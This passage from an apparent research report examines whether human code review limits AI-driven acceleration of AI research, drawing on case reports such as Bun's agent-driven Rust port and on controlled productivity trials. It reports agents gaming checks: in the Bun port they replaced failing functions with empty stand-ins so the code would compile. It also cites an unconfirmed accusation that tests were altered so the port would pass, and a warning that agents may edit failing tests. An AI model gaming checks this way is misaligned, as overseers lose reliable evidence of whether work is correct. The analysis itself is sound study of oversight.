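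This calculation treats the division of labour as fixed, but agents keep taking on new tasks. Benjamin Jones finds that the response weakens as machines improve at the tasks they already do and strengthens as they take over more tasks. Both happen at once, so the response could rise for years before a remaining human step brings it down. If it has been rising lately, as Cunningham and colleagues think, wider automation has so far outweighed the human bottlenecks. But a rising response does not show that a company could keep full human review and still accelerate later.

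### How the review rule changes the outcome

A company can change how much human time each pull request needs. To compare possible rules, suppose again that reviewers can clear 10 changes a day when they read everything. Agents submit 8 changes a day at first, and that number doubles each year while the number of reviewers stays the same. The growth rate and the shares in the table are invented for illustration.

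| Review rule | Most changes per day | Reviewers fall behind after | Effect on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every change in full | 10 | 4 months | Permanent ceiling |
| AI makes 60% of each review ten times faster | 22 | 1 year 5 months | Higher ceiling, still permanent |
| People read only risky changes, one in five | 50 | 2 years 8 months | Delay if the risky share keeps shrinking, otherwise a higher ceiling |
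| Automated review, people check 5% of changes | 200 | 4 years 8 months | Higher ceiling, still permanent |
| Automated review, people check 10 changes a day | No human limit | Never | Lower pace |

If reviewers read every change in full, each change takes the same human time however good the agents become, so review always limits how quickly the company can accept changes. The company can raise this limit by hiring more reviewers, but acceleration that depends on hiring is not self-sustaining.

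Amdahl's law also applies within review when AI helps the reviewers. An AI system might summarise a change, trace which files it affects and point out suspicious lines. If the reviewer still needs 40% of the original time to understand the change and decide, the team cannot review more than 25 changes a day, however fast the AI is. The limit would disappear only if the human time per change kept falling towards zero, and by then the person would probably no longer be reviewing the changes.

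If reviewers read only the risky changes, the figure of 50 is optimistic, because risky changes probably take longer to read than average. The long-run effect depends on the risky share. If it stays at one in five, the queue eventually overflows, as it does under full reading. If the company learns to recognise more kinds of change as safe, and the risky share halves each time submissions double, the reviewers can keep up indefinitely. Review would then delay the acceleration while the company gathered evidence about which changes it could leave to machines. The rule also shifts the risk to the sorting step, because nobody will read a dangerous change that a program has labelled safe.

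The effect of spot checks depends heavily on whether people check a fixed percentage of changes or a fixed number. Checking 5% takes more human time as submissions grow, so the reviewers eventually fall behind, while checking 10 a day takes the same time at any volume. The automated reviewers still use compute and raise false alarms, which slows progress. But if they use, say, a fifth of the agents' compute at every stage, research effort is lower by a constant proportion, and a given percentage gain in capability still raises it by the same percentage. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not change.

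If submissions increase but people still check the same number each day, faults spread further before anyone sees them. Suppose one change in a hundred contains the same hidden fault, the automated reviewers always miss it, and a person who reads the change always notices. People who check 10 random changes a day will find an example after about ten days on average. By then, about 10 faulty changes will have been accepted at 100 submissions a day, or about 100 at 1,000 a day. If later models train on code or data affected by the fault, finding it after ten days may not be enough to undo the damage.

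How far a company can safely rely on automated review depends on how often the review programs miss faults, and on whether they miss the same faults that coding agents introduce. Benjamin Jones notes that firms add verification work where mistakes are costly, and that AI systems that can check their own work could reduce the need for expensive human verification. In his terms, reliable automated review would take over one more human task, which would speed up research more than making agents better at coding.

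Ronacher imagines a company where machines write and review the code overnight and people rubber-stamp it in the morning. At a minute per change, one person could approve 480 changes in an eight-hour day, so requiring human approval for everything would hardly slow the company. But that person could not explain most of what they had approved. Ronacher argues that as long as only people can be accountable for what machines produce, people must be able to understand it, and a minute is rarely enough to understand a change.

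### Whether the bottleneck would last

All these models treat the way a company organises its work as fixed, but firms reorganise when one step holds up the rest. Most simply, a company whose AI becomes ten times more productive can spend less on AI and hire more reviewers. Benjamin Jones's model allows for this. With an elasticity of 0.25 and half the budget initially going to AI, his formula gives a doubling of output from the tenfold gain, compared with a 26% increase for the company with a fixed staff. The ceiling on output rises to about 2.5 times the original level but does not disappear, and the calculation assumes that enough good reviewers are available at the same wage.

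Dominic Coey (2025) objects more broadly that production functions are not fixed, because large gains in one sector create large incentives to find substitutes for whatever holds back another. For code review, this could mean isolating experiments so that their faults cannot reach shared code, or making every change easy to reverse. Automated checks could then replace much of the human reading. The elasticity estimate of 0.25 reflects how developers have worked with AI so far. The long-run value may well be higher, and if it rose above one, human effort would no longer cap output.

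The historical evidence for Coey's argument is mixed. Ronacher notes that when weaving sped up in industrial Britain, yarn became the constraint, and faster spinning followed. But Aghion and colleagues point out that machine computation became about 10^11 times faster between the 1940s and 2016, and economic growth did not accelerate, although firms had decades to reorganise around cheap computing. Removing one bottleneck often exposes another, so the argument is more convincing about review, a single step that a company can redesign, than about everything people do in AI research.

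Software may also be easier to reorganise than most industries. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts it with drug discovery and chips, where testing requires physical processes. Almost every stage of software development is digital, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without physical tests. This removes a bottleneck in testing, but a company can still create one by requiring a person's approval, and tests of new training methods can still need a lot of compute.

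The other objection is that much research code never gets a full review. A researcher may run a script once to test an idea and then delete it, so a fault in the script wastes one experiment. Suppose agents try 200 ideas a day and 5 work well enough to go into the shared training code. Reviewers who can clear 10 changes a day have time to spare, even though they could not read all 200 scripts. They would fall behind only if more than 10 ideas a day were worth adopting.

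Human review therefore slows AI research less than the total amount of code would suggest. If review took only 5% of the time in a research project, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from automating everything else to 20-fold. By then, choosing experiments and interpreting their results would probably slow the research more than review, unless machines had taken over those tasks too. Review slows work most where many changes go into shared code and a fault would be expensive, which is also where a company has most reason to keep it.

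## Case reports: which programming tasks tools have taken over

A company can more safely skip human review of a change if it has an easier way to check whether the change is right, as it does for some tasks. A compiler shows within seconds or minutes whether an edit has removed an error, but only someone who understands the code can judge a complaint that a function is confusing. If the difficulty of checking limits automation, tools should have advanced furthest in repairing flagged errors, followed by migrating old code, writing tests and, last, reviewing code.

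Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which a firm describes its own project. Firms tend to publish the projects that went well. Usually nobody did the same work without AI, so the time saved is an estimate by the people who ran the project. Google engineers Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) call *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* an experience report rather than a research study, because they did not compare their method with any other. A case report can still show that something is possible and what went wrong.

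### Repairing flagged errors

Suppose a linter reports an unused variable in the online shop's code. A coding agent reads the warning and the surrounding lines, deletes the variable, and reruns the linter and the tests. If the warning is gone and the tests still pass, the agent moves on to the next warning; otherwise, it tries another edit. Nobody has to look at each attempt, because rerunning the linter takes almost no time.

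The same loop works for compiler errors, and Bun's developers used it on a large scale. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the translated code had about 16,000 compiler errors at one point. He saved the errors to a file, grouped them by component and divided them among 64 agents. In each team of four, one agent fixed errors, two looked for faults in the fixes and one applied the corrections. The software newsletter writer Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that this stage took about 12 hours, much of it while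 Sumner's team slept.

Sumner had asked the agents to get the code to compile, and they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that both behaviors stopped within hours. But a person first had to notice the empty functions, because the compiler accepted them.

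### Code migration at Google

A migration changes how existing code works internally, often in thousands of places, ideally without users noticing. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a costly migration that Google's developers had previously done mostly by hand. The paper's system first searches the codebase for places that need to change, and a language model then helps developers make the edits.

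Three developers used an AI tool for 39 separate code migrations over twelve months. They submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, and the tool's model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

Both percentages give the model's share of the code that developers submitted, so they don't show how many of the model's attempts developers discarded. The time saved is also smaller than one would expect from the model's share of the edits. Developers presumably spent the remaining half of the time making edits that the model could not make and checking the ones it did.

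The estimate of time saved comes from three people who compared the work with earlier projects, which may have been harder or easier. Nikolov and colleagues also saw evidence of significant savings, but several of them worked on both papers, so their account adds little independent support. Both papers appeared in the first months of 2025, and Sumner had a much stronger model a year later.

### The port of Bun

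Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves. A program that uses memory after releasing it may crash, and one that never releases it slowly runs out. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that lead to crashes. But switching to Rust meant porting 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner thinks a port by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

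Sumner began by talking with Claude for three hours about how each common pattern in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and listed the answers in a table. Sumner read both documents and tested the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the codebase, and some ran commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies. About 64 agents could then work at a time, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. The agents had to fix the compiler errors, get Bun's basic commands to run, and then get its tests to pass, first on one machine and finally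 on six combinations of operating system and processor. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

On 14 May, 11 days after he started, Sumner merged a pull request that added just over a million lines. He had used about 50 automated workflows, most of which divided the work in the same way as the error repairs. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

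Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. For most of the 11 days he read what the agents produced and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Before merging, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust code, and he compared a lot of it side by side. He also confirmed that the tests were really running.

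Sumner did not read every line. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read a million lines. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the whole port by hand, so requiring one person to read everything would have removed most of the gain in speed.

The main check on correctness was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version as they had on the Zig version. On Linux the suite ran 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents could also compare each new file with the one it replaced, which is not possible when developers write a new feature. Gergely adds that a port like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing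 how well it will work.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and all had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert", a check that something is true, but Rust's compiler leaves "debug_assert" out of the version that users receive. One such check in Bun also added a file to a list, so the users' version skipped that step. Developers who tested a debug build saw nothing wrong, but for some users the browser stopped updating properly when they edited their code. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit.

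Rust protects less against memory errors in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they, rather than the compiler, are responsible for getting certain things right. In July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, partly because Bun relies on libraries written in C and C++. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026), a weekly digest of changes to Bun, mentions that developers fixed a serious memory error around the time of the merge with the help of Miri, a tool that looks for faults the Rust compiler cannot catch.

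Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, doubts that the test suite was an adequate check. Kelley created Zig, and Bun had been a donor to his foundation. He asks why a suite that could supposedly catch every mistake in a million lines of new Rust had not caught the many bugs in the old Zig. The comparison is a little unfair, since a port only has to preserve what the old program did, and the agents had the Zig code to compare against. But Kelley is right that the tests had gaps. If they missed old bugs, some of Bun's behaviour was untested, and the port could break it without any test failing. The 19 regressions fit this explanation.

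The Dutch trade press article *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, published by Techzine, reports that critics also accused the project of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, which does not rule out edits. The accusation is unconfirmed, but it matters because a test suite is a much weaker check if the agents can change it to suit their code.

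Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the port since a release on 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed in July that the copy he examined contained it. Sumner says that start-up became 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. He also lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times took memory use to 6,745 MB in the old version and 609 MB in the new. Prisma, an outside company that used the port for its Prisma Compute service, found that it behaved better under its own conditions than the last stable release, but thought that the unsafe code still needed an audit and the translated code still needed review.

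Other users waited much longer for a stable version. Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026). Version 1.4.1 followed two weeks later, and in its release notes Bun labels at least 15 of the fixed bugs as regressions in 1.4.0. One caused web requests to time out too early if their limit was four seconds or less. Bun does not say in the notes how many of these bugs came from the port. Version 1.4 also contained many new features and, as Willison notes, a claimed 2,900 other fixes, so the port may not explain the delay.

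Meanwhile, the agents kept submitting changes. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a rise of about 67 a day. In August, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) put the total number of open requests at more than 5,000. Both writers are critics of the project, and many of the requests may not have been worth merging. But the growing backlog resembles the overflowing queue in the simple model of review.

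The 11 days therefore cover the port only up to the merge. The stable release came about three and a half months after the first day. That is still less than a third of the year Sumner estimated for a port by hand, and a port by hand would have needed time for release work too.

### Writing tests

An agent that writes a test can immediately check that it compiles, gives the same result every time it runs, and exercises code that no earlier test reached. These checks don't establish that the test expects the right answer. Suppose a shop's code wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, and an agent reads the code and writes a test that expects the charge. The test passes, but it will fail when somebody fixes the code. Determining the right answer requires a written specification or a person who knows what the shop promised.

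Tests are easier to check when they reproduce a known bug, because a good test fails before the fix and passes after it. Bun's developers have automated most of this process. A program called a fuzzer feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, and detects failures. It passes each input that causes a failure to Claude, which submits a pull request that reproduces the bug and fixes it. People review these pull requests. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 pull requests. Human review is not a bottleneck at that rate, because the fuzzer filters out inputs that cause no failure.

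The greater danger comes from agents that write code and tests together. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) warns that an agent may change what a program does and then edit the failing test so that it passes. He advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. A migration is less exposed to this problem if its tests already exist and the agents are not allowed to edit them.

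### Automated review

An automated reviewer gives a language model the edited lines of a pull request, often with related files and the project's rules. The model looks for faults and posts a comment beside each suspect line, usually with a suggested fix. A person then decides whether the comment is right and whether to merge the change. In the Bun port, other agents also decided whether the comments were right.

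Sumner kept the roles apart because he believes a model, like a person, is biased towards code it has just written. He gave his reviewing agents the changes but none of the author's reasoning, and he instructed them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then released the memory that held it. Because the library finishes closing the connection slightly later, it would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewing agent spotted the fault before the merge.

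Examples like this show that the tools catch real bugs, but not how many they miss. A measure of accuracy needs two numbers: precision, the share of comments that are correct, and the catch rate, the share of real defects that the tool finds. A tool can improve either one at the expense of the other by commenting less or more. Most of the figures that Osmani collects come from companies that sell the tools or from benchmarks he reports at second hand:

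- CodeRabbit, a widely used tool, came top overall in an independent benchmark in early 2026 with a precision of about 49%, so roughly half its comments were false alarms.
- In a different benchmark CodeRabbit caught 44% of the bugs, and a rival called Greptile caught 82% but raised more false alarms.
- Anthropic says its engineers marked under 1% of its own reviewer's findings as incorrect.

These numbers are hard to compare because in a benchmark somebody decides in advance which comments count as correct, while Anthropic's figure depends on its engineers bothering to mark bad comments. That figure also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed. At a catch rate of 44%, more than half the bugs in that benchmark would have reached the codebase if nothing else had stopped them.

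Osmani also describes a trial in which an engineer ran four review tools on 146 real pull requests over three and a half weeks. The tools flagged 617 separate places in the code, but 93% of these had a flag from only one tool and none had flags from all four. On average, each tool flagged at most about 28% of the places (679 findings divided by four, out of 617). This could mean either that most comments were right and every tool missed most of what the others found, or that most were wrong and the tools raised many false alarms. With so little overlap, a clean report from a single tool is weak evidence that a change has no faults.

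Osmani concludes that teams with a lot at stake should run two tools of different design. When models from the same family write, review and judge the code, they may share blind spots and agree on a wrong answer. Bun's port had this risk because Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, though the compiler and the tests did not depend on Claude's judgement. Osmani also thinks models rarely point out a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as how the online shop should treat discounts.

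### Does the cost of checking predict automation?

| Task | Cheapest check | What AI did without a person | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flagged errors | Run the compiler or linter again | Repaired about 16,000 errors in Bun | Whether the repairs were genuine |
| Migrating code | Run existing tests and compare with the old program | Wrote 69% of the edits at Google and nearly all the code in Bun's port | The method, and whether to merge |
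| Writing tests | Run the test before and after a repair | Reproduced crashes that a fuzzer had found | What the right answer is, and whether to merge |
| Reviewing code | None for bugs that the reviewer misses | Found faults, which other agents fixed in Bun's port | Which changes to make, and who is answerable |

The expected order holds fairly well for the first three tasks. People looked at very few of the individual error repairs, sampled the migrated code, and reviewed each pull request from the fuzzer. Records of ordinary projects show a similar pattern. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, which often contained refactoring, new tests or documentation. Developers merged nearly 55% of them without revision. The paper also cites a study of 7,122 pull requests in popular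 projects, which found that developers accepted agents' work less often than people's, especially for complex tasks such as new features and bug fixes. Both studies used agents from 2025 or earlier, and developers had probably discarded the worst attempts before submitting.

But the effort of checking cannot explain everything. Google's developers and Sumner both migrated existing code, but AI did far more of the work in Sumner's migration, a year later. Better models surely account for part of the difference. Bun's unusually thorough tests and Sumner's willingness to take risks may account for the rest, but two case reports are not enough to separate these causes.

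Automated review fits the order least well. Its output is hard to check, yet it has spread quickly. Osmani cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot tool. Automated review has probably spread because a wrong comment does little harm when a person can dismiss it. The harm a mistake does therefore matters, as well as the effort of finding it. Sumner could let agents act on review comments without asking him because the compiler and tests ran afterwards and would catch many bad corrections.

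Some of the software that AI companies use to build models is as easy to check as a code migration, and in the same way. An agent that rewrites training code to make it run faster can check that the new version produces the same numbers as the old one.

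## Controlled experiments on coding speed, code quality and review

The engineers who ran the migrations at Google and Bun could only estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In a controlled experiment, researchers measure this by randomly choosing who may use AI, or on which tasks, and comparing the results.

### Why chance has to decide

Usage records are a poor substitute for controlled experiments because people choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where the early adopters of AI tools had already been submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Anyone who simply compared users with non-users there would have attributed that earlier difference to AI. The choice of tasks causes the same problem, because if developers give an agent only the easy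 jobs, those jobs will be finished quickly whether or not the agent helped.

When a trial assigns the tool by coin flip, the groups differ only in the tool and by luck. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck might produce, and usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range that, recalculated each time, would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. If the range includes zero, the tool may have had no effect.

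A trial measures effects only for the people, tasks and tools it includes. AI models improve so quickly that most published trials tested tools that developers have since replaced.

### Trials of early assistants

In an early trial, Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers, recruited through a freelancing site, to write a simple web server. Some could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Those programmers took 56% less time than the others, with an interval of 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

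In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) used a task meant to be closer to daily work at a large company. In the summer of 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code. Half the engineers could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The task ended when the code passed its tests, so these times exclude review by a colleague.

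In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyse much larger trials that three companies ran during ordinary work. Between 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. The trials covered 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

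Many of the developers never tried the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing users with non-users would have reintroduced self-selection, so the economists compared everyone who had an invitation with everyone who did not, then scaled up the difference to estimate the gain among users. For example, if the invited group completes 10% more pull requests and 40% of its members use the tool, the gain among users is 25%, assuming the invitation affected nobody else. Scaling up also magnifies the noise in the data, which was already high because developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks. At Microsoft, the clearest gains came from recent hires and junior staff.

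### The 2025 slowdown

A count of pull requests can rise without any more work getting done, because a developer can split one task into several requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. In this METR trial, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Random assignment then determined, for nearly all of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each task took, including changes made after a colleague's review.

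Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among experts outside the study, economists had predicted a 39% time saving and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6), so their error was specifically about AI's effect.

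Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the tool, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, where it could help least. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the models did not follow.

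The trial had only 16 developers, too few to show how much each of these causes contributed. Becker and colleagues also say that AI may speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result even in the projects they studied. Models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two models used in the trial.

### Developers who won't work without AI

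METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results indicate that the slowdown had probably ended, but they don't establish that AI was saving time.

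METR treats the figures with caution because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take four hours each by hand and two with AI, and the other five take two hours each either way. AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 20, a saving of a third. If the developer keeps three of the first five out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 22%. If all five are left out, it falls to zero, even though AI is as useful as before.

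For this reason METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. That seems right, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. In the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI helped on average, so it may not have been unusually helpful for some of the tasks they held back. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people who would otherwise have accepted working without AI.

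Agents also make it harder to measure how long work takes. Developers often work on something else while an agent runs, and some found it hard to say how long either job had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

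### Reported and measured speed

Companies and researchers often survey people about how much AI helps them because surveys are cheap. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more *value* respondents produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

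AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value, because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may matter little to the project, and without AI nobody would have built it.

The table shows each result as a multiple, calculated from the published percentages, so that the survey can be compared with the trials. A multiple of 1 means no change.

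| Evidence | Tools | Multiple with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers writing a web server | Early Copilot | 2.3 | 1.3 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | Copilot, 2022–23 | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Paradis and colleagues, Google | Google's tools, 2024 | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Becker and colleagues, open source | Early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
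| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 | Self-reported |
| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reported |

Better tools could explain some of the gap between the survey and the trials, and overestimation probably explains some too. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, their real speed multiple would be about 2 and their value multiple between 0.9 and 1.3. These figures are only illustrative, because the factor comes from 16 people using older tools and nobody knows whether it applies in 2026.

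METR gives several reasons to doubt the gains reported in the survey. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

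The same caution applies to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported, which the growth model used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

Writing code faster is of little use if the project rejects the code. Many coding benchmarks give an agent a real bug report and count its fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In March, METR (2026) compared this standard with the judgement of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, one such benchmark, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

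The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the reported problem, despite passing the tests. Tests therefore miss faults that reviewers can see, but reviewers are also inconsistent. They rejected almost a third of changes that their projects had once accepted, although the artificial setting, in which maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, may explain some of those rejections.

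METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a pull request after comments. Code quality also improved from model to model, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. A current agent with one round of review might do much better. The original human patches were also small, changing about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about large features, where there is more room for both good and bad design.

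### Understanding and maintaining the code

Code that passes review may still be hard to change later. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help. The researchers found no loss of maintainability. That is reassuring about the code, but AI may also affect how well the original developer understands it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave short generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model much weaker than those of 2026.

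The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They could not reliably recognise which functions it contained or explain what parts of it did. All the students then had to extend their websites using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, largely because they started with more complete websites. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse.

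With the agent, students who knew less about web programming submitted websites as good as those of more knowledgeable students, but understood their own websites less well. If the same happened at a company, a good pull request would no longer be evidence that its author understands the change, and a reviewer who asked why a line is there might not get a useful answer. But professionals who know they will have to maintain the code may take more care than students working for extra credit. Students who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically had lower scores, so working habits probably matter too, though these students may have been less interested in the task.

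### Do AI reviewers help people find defects?

If AI produces more code than people can read carefully, companies will want AI to help review it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this kind of help with 29 developers. They did some reviews without help and started others from a review written by ChatGPT, whose comments they could keep, change or discard.

With the AI review, the developers found more minor defects but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they took no less time and felt no more confident, according to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They had to check whether each comment was correct, which used up time the review might have saved. The comments also drew their attention to the places ChatGPT had flagged, and a reviewer who follows the comments may miss a serious fault elsewhere.

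Results from a 2024 AI reviewer may not apply to the tools of 2026, which can search the codebase and run programs before they comment. The experiment also does not show whether people overlook more faults in AI-written code than in a colleague's. METR's maintainers found many problems in AI patches, but nobody had established beforehand which patches were faulty, so the share of faults they caught is unknown. To compare the two kinds of code, researchers would have to plant known faults in both and count how many the reviewers found, with and without an AI reviewer.

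Developers may prefer a tool because it makes work feel easier, which is a real benefit but not evidence that they find more faults. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred reviews that began with the AI's comments, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But the students preferred coding agents even though they knew they understood less, and METR's developers believed AI had sped them up when it had not.

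### From coding speed to research speed

In the growth model's original calibration, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to multiply research effort by about 12 for acceleration to sustain itself. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required multiple falls to about 3.2. Only the small trial with freelancers has an interval in the table that reaches 3.2. However, all the trials tested tools older than Claude Opus 4.8, and the latest one lost many of the people and tasks that AI might have helped most. The trials are good evidence that the feedback was weak up to late 2025, but they cannot rule out a much stronger effect since then.

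Faster coding also raises total research effort by less than the speed multiple. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, a team that works 1.22 times as fast, like METR's returning developers, increases its total research effort by about 7%. At the self-reported multiple of 3, the increase would be 44%. Both figures assume that AI speeds up everything the researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, an assumption that none of these trials tested.

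However, a trial with fixed tasks misses the benefit of work that people would not have attempted without AI. For example, if AI cuts an extra analysis from two days to ten minutes, a researcher might run it and learn that an expensive experiment is pointless. Much research code also resembles the small new projects where Becker and colleagues thought AI could help most. A company's shared training code is probably closer to the large, mature projects in which experienced developers were slower with AI. AI could therefore speed up trying out ideas more than building the successful ones into the next model.

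The speed trials also leave out the reviewer's time. METR counted the hours that developers spent responding to reviews, but not the hours their colleagues spent reading the code. This may bias the results in AI's favor. In records of ordinary projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. If AI saves an author 30 minutes on a change but adds 20 minutes to the review, a trial that times only the author reports a saving of 30 minutes, while the team saves only 10. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, the team may merge fewer changes than before.

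## Records of developers at work: code written, reviewed and released

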